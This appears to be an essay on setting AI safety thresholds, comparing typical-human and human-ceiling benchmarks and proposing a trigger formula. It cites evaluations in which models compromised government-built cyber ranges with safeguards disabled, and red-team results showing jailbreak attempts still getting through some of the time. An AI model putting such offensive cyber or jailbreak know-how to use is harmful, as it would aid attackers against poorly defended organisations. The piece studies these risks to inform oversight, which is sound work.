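Mollick (2026) is more favourable in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, saying that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies as AGI, defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. Mollick also thinks its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors. That may be true of office work, but the mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*, which Fable 5.2 also took, were often as simple as miscounting the objects in a picture.

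### Which benchmark comes first

By November 2026, AI had helped to pass the human ceiling in mathematics, but no published result showed a system matching typical people at everything they can do. One remaining gap was on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar game-like environments. People can solve every environment. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that the best AI score with the standard setup was Claude Fable 5.2's 79 per cent.

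A trigger set at the human ceiling in one field can therefore fire before one set at typical human performance in every field. The table gives an example with invented dates.

| Ability | System passes the typical person | System passes the best person | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 2023 | 2026 | 3 |
| Designing experiments | 2025 | 2032 | 7 |
| Counting objects in pictures | 2028 | 2029 | 1 |
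| All three | 2028 | 2032 | 4 |

The system passes the typical person before the best human, both on each single ability and on all three together. But it passes the best human mathematician in 2026, two years before it can match a typical person at all three abilities.

We can assume that a system will reach the typical-human benchmark before the human ceiling only if both cover the same abilities, so a rule has to specify which abilities it covers. In this example, a company that waited for the typical-human benchmark before preparing for superhuman mathematics would be two years late. Nor could the company take superhuman mathematics as a sign that the system could do everything an ordinary person can, because that would still be two years away.

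The same model can also rank differently in different fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

### How long single skills have taken

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects older cases in which machines moved through the range of human skill. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from an amateur's rating of 1300 to a world champion's rating of 2800. A player rated 1300 could expect to score about one point in 5,600 games against the champion. A checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and another beat the second-highest-rated player ever in 1994. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range, and they had not beaten the top professionals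 by 2013, when the data ended.

Systems playing the television quiz *Jeopardy!* took only two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to beating the best player in 2011. But champions are far better than ordinary contestants, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

Even the chess figure measures the time from a practised amateur's level to the champion's, rather than from a typical person's. Most adults play little or no chess, and a rating of 1300 would put someone well above them.

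Recent systems have moved much faster. In 2025, GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics in *A Definition of AGI*, whose standard is a highly proficient, educated adult. In 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

AI performance in forecasting has changed almost as quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals.

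| Period | Bot team's score relative to the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Progress was not steady, and extrapolating from the first four results would have predicted a widening gap. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, so the bots had not passed the best individuals. Only the best bots had caught up, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

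Other contests give similar results. In 2025, de Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 considered them close to human performance (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on another test, ForecastBench.

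ARC-AGI-3 shows even faster progress, but over a lower part of the range. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that frontier models scored under 1 per cent when the foundation launched the test in March 2026. By November, two models had passed 70 per cent with the standard setup, and GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9 per cent with the setup that preserved its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, and had in effect matched people. The test therefore measures how long models took to get from almost nothing to human level, but not how long they would need to get from there to the level of the best human.

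| Skill | Part of the range covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Amateur to world champion | About 40 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| Go | Most of the range from beginner to professional | About 25 years |
| *Jeopardy!* | Lower champion level to best player | 2 to 3 years |
| Mathematics | Proficient adult to a proof no human had found | 1 to 2 years |
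| Forecasting | Far behind a professional team to roughly level | About 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Near zero to 70 per cent or more of the human standard | About 8 months |

Recent AI systems have moved between the benchmarks in much less time than older ones, but the times are not fully comparable. Chess and checkers programs crossed a wide range of skill, while the forecasting bots crossed only a narrow range near the top. Selection also affects the comparison, because people write about skills that have just improved suddenly and seldom about those that have not. Mathematics is the most impressive case, because AI systems started near an educated adult's level and ended beyond anything a person had done.

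Some striking improvements can't go in the table. Mantell and Stewart report that, in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty. There are no results from human players under the same conditions, so nobody can say which part of the human range the models crossed.

### Why a wide range need not mean a slow crossing

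Some people expect AI to pass quickly from ordinary to exceptional human ability because human brains are so alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together on a scale of all possible minds. If so, an AI that had progressed from nothing to the village idiot's level would soon reach Einstein's.

AI Impacts replies that the human range seems large compared with the space below it. In one round of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design. The slow progress of chess and Go programs is also evidence against a narrow human range.

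But AI Impacts argues that differences between people reveal little about how hard it is to improve a machine, so it doesn't conclude that future progress will be slow. Every generation inherits some new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will differ in ability whether or not the best brain would be easy to improve. Similarly, a faulty spark plug makes a car slower, but knowing this doesn't help an engineer design a faster car. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has almost the same brain structure as a healthy person, but nobody would infer that an AI as capable as the brain-dead person could easily become as capable as the healthy one.

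The time a system takes to cross the human range is the distance divided by the speed, and the distance must be in units of engineering work. Human statistics give it only in other units, such as standard deviations, and nobody knows how many months of research each standard deviation would take.

The speed of progress also changes. A chess program that gained 1,500 rating points in 40 years averaged about 38 points a year. At 500 points a year, the same gain would have taken three years. Chess programmers improved only chess programs, while a company that trains a general model can improve many skills at once. Cotra and Denain found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, which is another reason not to extend old rates into the future.

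### Human experts on Epoch's scale

To compare distances across many skills, researchers need people and models on one scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to build one in 2026, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. The method, which is closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In its basic form,

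score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The Lab added groups of people to the data as if each group were another model.

| Group | Estimated capability | When frontier models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
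| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet, at the time of the analysis |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The domain expert is exactly halfway between the average human and the top performer. Models took about two and a half years to go from the average human's level to the domain expert's. At the same speed, they would reach the top performer's level in late 2027, as the Lab forecasts, about five years after matching the average human.

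The human data are too thin to support such a precise forecast. Most groups have only two to four scores. The Lab lists only two scores for top performers, which is a very small basis for a human ceiling. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent on a mathematics test, and the top player on GeoBench, a geography test, also scored 90 per cent. One of the scores for skilled generalists comes from a single doctoral student in computer science.

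Scores for the same group can also differ widely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one sample of experts scored 81.2 per cent and another 69.7 per cent. If *a* were 1, the two samples would be 0.63 apart on the scale, or about nine months of AI progress at the recent rate. The Lab's 95 per cent interval for the top-performer forecast is only ten months wide, from May 2027 to March 2028, so it can hardly include much of the uncertainty about human scores.

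The most serious weakness is the choice of benchmarks. The Lab used only 30 of the 38, mainly technical and scientific ones, because people and models find different things hard. With all 38, the average human ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for AI, so the method gave them a lot of credit for passing, while the generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests. The scale ranks people sensibly only without the tests on which AI is unusually weak, so it can't show that AI has passed the average person in general.

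After a reader objected that the average human is still employable, the Lab accepted that its results apply only to technical and scientific benchmarks, and that a model at the "domain expert" level may not be able to do an expert's job.

Newer models have also made part of the analysis out of date. Its strongest model was GPT-5, with a capability of 2.81. On FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, teams totalling about 40 exceptional students and experts together solved 35 per cent in four and a half hours with internet access. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the collection's hardest tier. The questions and time limits differ, but in mathematics, models seem to have passed the committee of experts, and probably the top performer too, about a year before the forecast date.

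### Legg's three to six years

In December 2025 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent and expected full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The Lab's estimate of about five years from the average human to the top performer falls within that range. Chess took far longer, and the recent progress in mathematics took less time.

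Legg's forecast compares two levels that each cover every ability, so none of these figures tests it directly. Minimal AGI arrives when the last ability reaches the typical level, and full AGI when the last ability reaches the ceiling. The last ability may not be the same in both cases. In the invented example above, counting objects is the last to reach the typical level, and designing experiments is the last to reach the ceiling.

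The time between the two levels is at least the crossing time of the last ability to reach the typical level, because that ability still has to get to the ceiling. It is at most the longest crossing time of any ability. In the example, these limits are one year and seven years, and the actual time is four years.

Legg's forecast therefore holds only if at least one ability takes three years or more to go from the typical human level to the human ceiling, and the last ability to reach the typical level gets to the ceiling within six years. The first condition is easy to believe, but the second is harder to judge because nobody knows which ability will be last.

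The fast crossings of 2025 and 2026 support the forecast only up to a point. In mathematics, a computer can check each step immediately, so a system can practise on a huge number of problems. Forecasters at least learn the answers within months. Legg's full AGI also has to produce new theories in physics and great symphonies, which can't be checked as quickly. A system might think of a correct theory in an afternoon, but the experiment that confirms it might take years to build. Assessors would have to count that time too, unless they declared full AGI before anyone knew whether the theory was true.

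## Which benchmark gives warning before serious harm

A safety trigger has to fire long before assessors could settle whether a system has produced a true theory in physics. A system can do serious damage with only a few human abilities, and the level of ability it needs depends on the harm.

### The ability each harm requires

An AI system becomes dangerous as a source of help with making pathogens when it reaches the level of a competent expert. The typical human is too low a benchmark for this harm, because a novice needs a specialist's knowledge to make a dangerous pathogen. The human ceiling is too high, because the greatest virologist in history would know far more than a novice needs to copy a pathogen that already exists.

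On a written test, models reached that level in 2025. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) gave virologists questions matched to their own specialities. They averaged 22.1 per cent with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of them. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models or only the internet, and the models made no clear difference. Only 5.2 per cent of the model users finished the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. That is about four people and five, so the trial can't rule out a real benefit, and models have improved a great deal since then. Still, it suggests that a model can beat experts on a written test some time before it can enable a novice to succeed in the laboratory,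 so the expert comparison is still useful as an early warning.

Inventing a new kind of biological weapon is harder and takes ability near the top of the human range. It is the only harm considered here for which a threshold close to the field's ceiling seems right.

Attacks on computer networks need less skill than people tend to assume. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that real attacks are much simpler than most hacking-contest problems, because criminals want easy money rather than a challenge. Opportunistic attackers can still make good use of flaws that are years old, and in September 2026 Sanabria had seen little evidence that using AI to find new ones was becoming normal. A system with the skill of an ordinary practitioner could therefore do a lot of harm by attacking many poorly defended targets. But an attacker probably needs an expert's skill to break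 into a well-defended network.

In AI research, the danger is that AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*, describes this as a feedback loop that is already under way, though in 2025 Aguirre judged that systems could not yet improve themselves without people. The loop can speed up well before a system can replace a researcher. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

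1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*).

With *k* = 10, AI has to do only 56 per cent of the work to double the speed, even if it is useless at the rest. The calculation assumes that the steps follow one another and that researchers have enough computing power, which they often don't. Even so, a system could double the speed by doing most research tasks as well as a competent professional, without being a genius. Epoch AI's finding that the best models of November 2026 still fell short of its own employees is therefore only partly reassuring.

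Mass persuasion requires even less capability. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without those details, it was not significantly more persuasive than a person. The human debaters were ordinary participants, so the study compared GPT-4 with typical humans. GPT-4 was already two years old when the paper was published.

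An AI system with ordinary persuasive skill becomes dangerous by talking to a great many people. Suppose it changes one mind in every hundred conversations, no better than a volunteer canvassing door to door. A volunteer who has 20 conversations a day changes one mind every five days, while a system that has a million conversations a day changes 10,000 minds daily. The hard part is getting a million people to listen, and being better at arguing helps little with that. Typical human skill is therefore the level at which persuasion becomes dangerous, provided that whoever runs the system can reach a large audience.

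The same applies to cheap copies doing ordinary work, which could put many people out of work or let a small group run a fraud that would once have needed thousands of accomplices. As Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity* points out, a coordinated group of human-level agents could meet even the definition of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*. How much a large group can achieve depends on the work. Ten thousand clerks can process ten thousand claims but can't necessarily produce one new theory, although most organisations mainly need work that is more like processing claims.

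| Harm | What the system must do | Human level that marks the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Novice makes a known pathogen | Supply specialist knowledge | Competent expert |
| Team makes a new kind of weapon | Original research | Near the field ceiling |
| Attacks on poorly defended networks | Use known flaws against many targets | Ordinary practitioner |
| Attacks on well-defended networks | Find new ways in | Expert |
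| Faster AI research | Do most of the work quickly | Competent professional |
| Mass persuasion | Talk to very many people | Typical human |
| Cheap copies of ordinary workers | Do routine work reliably at low cost | Typical human |

Aguirre's account of risk helps explain why no single human rank fits every row. He argues that the greatest risk comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, which only humans have combined so far. A percentile measures only intelligence. A chess program far above the human ceiling is harmless, but a system of middling intelligence could do considerable damage if it can work alone for weeks on almost anything.

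### When a trigger has to fire

Knowing where the danger lies is not enough to place a trigger, because safeguards take time to install and the system keeps improving in the meantime. The trigger should therefore be at

*T* = *D* − *vL* − *zs*.

*D* is the dangerous level of ability, *v* is the speed of progress, and *L* is the time needed to install the safeguards. The system improves by *vL* during installation, so work has to start by the time its true ability reaches *D* − *vL*. But assessors see only a measured score, which may be too low. If *s* is the standard deviation of the measurement error, setting the trigger at a score of *D* − *vL* − *zs* allows for that error. A more cautious rule-maker would choose a larger *z*. With normally distributed errors, a *z* of 1.64 makes the trigger fire in time in 95 cases out of 100.

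Take an invented case in which an ability becomes dangerous at 3 SD above the median adult. Systems improve by 0.2 SD a month, the safeguards take six months, and the measurement error is 0.3 SD. Then

*T* = 3 − (0.2 × 6) − (1.64 × 0.3) = 3 − 1.2 − 0.49 ≈ 1.3 SD,

or about the 90th percentile. The danger itself is at the level of one adult in 740, so a rule-maker who set the trigger there would be six months late even with perfect measurement.

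Small changes in the assumptions move the trigger a long way.

| Change to the example | Trigger (SD above the median) | Percentile of adults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90th |
| Progress is twice as fast | 0.1 | 54th |
| Safeguards take 12 months | 0.1 | 54th |
| Measurement error is twice as large | 0.8 | 79th |
| Assessors test only every three months | 0.7 | 76th |
| *D* and *v* are uncertain too | 0.7 | 77th |

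Doubling either the speed of improvement or the time the safeguards take moves the trigger almost to the median. If testing is infrequent, a system that just misses the trigger can improve by another 0.6 SD before the next test.

The formula treats the dangerous level and the speed of progress as known, and the last row corrects for this. Suppose the estimate of *D* has an error of 0.5 SD and the estimate of *v* has an error of 0.05 SD a month, or 0.3 SD over six months. If the errors are independent, the combined error is √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.66 SD, which replaces *s*. In practice the uncertainty about *D* is probably the largest, since nobody can run the experiment that would measure it. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty, and using the combined error is one way to do that.

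Suppose now that an ability becomes dangerous only at the human ceiling, about 6.4 SD above the mean if scores are exactly normal. With the other numbers unchanged, the trigger should be 1.7 SD below the ceiling, at 4.7 SD, a level that about one person in 800,000 reaches. Setting the trigger at the ceiling makes sense only if the danger begins at least 1.7 SD beyond the best human performance.

The formula also assumes steady progress, but companies release models in steps. If a single step is larger than *vL* + *zs*, a system can go from below the trigger to above the danger level without a test in between. Testing during training reduces this risk, as does a lower trigger.

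### The typical human as a safety trigger

Defenders of the typical-human benchmark can point out that auditors can measure median human performance cheaply and precisely, which makes it hard for a company to dispute that it has crossed the threshold.

The median's second advantage is that it gives more time to prepare. In the invented case, a system passes the median 15 months before it becomes dangerous, and safeguards take six months, which leaves nine to spare. If progress speeds up to 0.4 SD a month, the warning shrinks to seven and a half months, which is still enough. A trigger at the 90th percentile would then give only about four. Given how quickly recent systems have moved through parts of the human range, rule-makers have good reason to prefer a trigger that still works if they have underestimated the speed of progress.

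A typical-human benchmark also gives some protection against harms that nobody has thought of. Rule-makers can't choose which experts to compare a system with when the danger is unknown, but they can notice when systems begin to do what ordinary people do and ask what would happen if there were millions of such systems. For persuasion, and for harms that come from running many cheap copies, ordinary human ability is already dangerous, so a trigger at the median would, if anything, come too late.

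The obvious objection to using typical humans as the benchmark is that it would cause false alarms. Calculators passed the typical human at arithmetic decades ago, and chess programs passed the typical human at chess not long after. If one in twenty systems that pass the median in some skill later becomes dangerous, a company would install safeguards unnecessarily nineteen times. After nineteen false alarms, its engineers are likely to assume the twentieth is false too. How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. Nineteen unnecessary rounds of testing would be a nuisance, but nineteen unnecessary pauses would probably end the policy.

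A more serious objection is that typical performance is unrelated to the worst harms. Most people can do almost nothing in specialised fields such as virology, so a system can reach their level while it can do almost nothing either, and reaching it doesn't show how near the danger is. A rule-maker could avoid this by requiring typical performance on every task instead of one, but would then risk getting the warning too late. GPT-6.2 Astra still makes mistakes when counting objects in pictures, and it might become a capable hacker before it can count them as reliably as an ordinary person.

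### The human ceiling as a safety trigger

The argument for the ceiling starts from the experience every society has had with brilliant people, some of them criminals. Societies developed their laws, locks and armies in response to what such people could do. We know roughly how much damage a gifted poisoner or an excellent hacker causes, because there have been many of them. For abilities beyond the best human's, we have no past cases from which to estimate the risk, and no defender has practised against such an opponent.

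People also lose the ability to check a system's work as it surpasses them. Experts can review the work of a system at their own level, though slowly and at some expense. If it surpasses the best of them, they may be unable to tell a sound plan from a disastrous one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an early example, because computers can check it but people can hardly read it, and no such automated check exists for most real-world plans.

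A threshold set at the human ceiling would rarely be crossed, so it suits drastic measures. A government is more likely to enforce a development pause on a few systems that have outperformed every human than on every system that can write a decent essay.

Even so, the human ceiling comes too late for most of the harms in the table. In the invented case, the harm becomes possible at 3 SD. A system that gains 0.2 SD a month would then take another 17 months to reach the ceiling of 6.4 SD, and the safeguard would start only at that point. Nobody could be sure when the system had reached the ceiling, either, because nobody can measure the human maximum.

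The argument from experience is also flawed because speed and copying can make a system unprecedented even if it is no better than the best human at anything. The experts societies have dealt with need sleep, salaries and years of training, and they sometimes refuse to take part. No society has faced ten thousand experts who work day and night for anyone who pays. If safeguards should start where experience ends, they should start some way below the human ceiling.

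Comparing AI with everything humans have achieved together, including whole armies and companies, as a defender of the human ceiling could propose, would set a much higher bar and make the trigger fire even later.

### Thresholds that name the dangerous task

Some people would abandon both benchmarks. They argue that "human level" is only a stand-in for the abilities that matter, and a worse one as systems approach it. A system's failure at some human skill is reassuring only if the harm depends on that skill. Chess programs beat grandmasters who probably judged positions better, because the programs could search many more moves. Go programs that could defeat the best players had a weakness that average players could exploit. A system that lacks a skill every human expert has may still get the same result in another way, so a threshold should be defined by the result.

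The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues lean this way. Of nine ways to justify a threshold, they agreed most with basing capability thresholds on threat models, which set out who might cause a harm and how. They also generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and different thresholds for different capabilities. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a working example, since it describes what a model can do to hardened targets without human help and does not compare the model with people.

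This seems right about the pass mark, but it is much less clear that a rule-maker can choose the task without human comparisons, even when the rule itself no longer mentions people. A "hardened" network is one that its designers have secured against the attackers they know about, and until recently those were all people. A threshold for helping novices needs a comparison group of novices who work without the system, because otherwise nobody can tell how much it helped.

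That is still an improvement, because to calibrate a task, a rule-maker needs to know only whether success at it would bring the harm closer. The people involved don't have to be a random sample, and nobody has to find the best hacker alive or decide whether "typical" means the median adult or the median graduate.

Task thresholds have two other weaknesses. They cover only the listed dangers, whereas a measure of general ability might detect an unlisted one. Also, a threshold set at the dangerous task itself is at *D*, which leaves no lead time. OpenAI tries to address this with a High level below the Critical one. In general, the trigger has to be an easier task that systems will master at least *L* months before the dangerous one. Choosing that task requires predicting how quickly systems will get from one to the other, and in 2026 the people who build such tests got that prediction wrong.

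### The test that fell early

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and records whether a model can take them over. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat its hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a fictional company that produces commercially sensitive research. AISI planted no weak path for models to find in this range, as it had in earlier ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

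GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is good evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in twenty.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
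| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The widely reported run took just over five hours, much less than the median, and cost about $50. At the median cost, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs. No criminal group could hire human experts at that price, which illustrates the argument about copying.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the results don't describe the models as customers get them. The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models extra access at the start. But Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did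 original security research that AISI had not seen before.

#### The comparator

The test measures models against a network rather than people. A model passes if it can compromise a company that follows many accepted security practices. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold.

A comparison with humans would have given an earlier but vaguer warning. In 2025 GPT-5 came 25th in one of that year's hardest hacking contests, ahead of 93 per cent of the human entrants. A trigger at the 90th percentile of entrants would have fired then, roughly a year before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, though one that required first place would not have. But in 2025 no model had yet completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company, so contest rank was a poor guide to what a model could do to a real network.

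#### How much warning earlier models gave

The warning began with that small simulation, The Last Ones. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and was also the first model to beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version's 3 of 10 on The Last Ones.

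AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so a rule-maker who had used The Last Ones as a trigger would have had about seven months between the first success on a weak network and reliable success on a strong one. Safeguards took six months in the invented case, so that would have been just enough time if the rule-maker had acted immediately on three successes in ten.

The people closest to the tests did not expect it to be so short. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and models beat it the first time AISI used it. *L* should therefore also include the time needed to build the next test, which here would have taken up most of the seven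 months.

Tests of separate skills gave little sign of how much better GPT-6 Astra would do than GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, which Sol never solved and Astra solved in every run it completed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Sol already succeeded in 94 per cent of short network-attack tasks and 85 per cent of tasks on finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent on both. At evading detection, the two models scored 51 and 52 per cent.

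Part of the explanation may be that errors multiply over a long task. Aguirre points out that someone attempting a 20-step task must be about 97 per cent reliable at each step to succeed half the time. At 85 per cent reliability, the chance of completing all 20 steps is about 4 per cent. A real attacker can retry a failed step, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a modest improvement on each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing the whole task. An assessor who watched only the scores on short tasks would have seen gradual improvement while the ability to complete long tasks rose sharply.

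Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it had not seen the model successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI then found that the same model could take over a hardened network. The two assessors used different tests and may have meant different things by "hardened". Still, a company that relied only on the first evaluation might have put Astra below the Critical level. The term *zs* is meant to allow for this kind of error, and the disagreement between two competent assessors suggests that *s* is not small.

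OpenAI handled this uncertainty fairly well by tightening its controls in August, about three months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Acting when one can't rule out a danger amounts to choosing a positive *z*.

Some safeguards were still imperfect when OpenAI described its preparations for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and further restricts the riskier ones, so ten attempts from one account should be less likely to succeed than that. Even so, *L* should run until the safeguards work well enough, which may be some time after a company switches them on.

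It is also unclear whose *L* a rule should use. A laboratory can tighten its own security within months, but hospitals, councils and small companies also have to secure their networks before someone less scrupulous has a similar model, and many take years to replace old software. Narayan said that the science of defence has to move faster than the science of offence, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. If the safeguard in the invented case includes securing those networks and takes 18 months, the trigger falls to 1.1 SD below the median, or about the 14th percentile of adults, so even the typical human is too high a benchmark.
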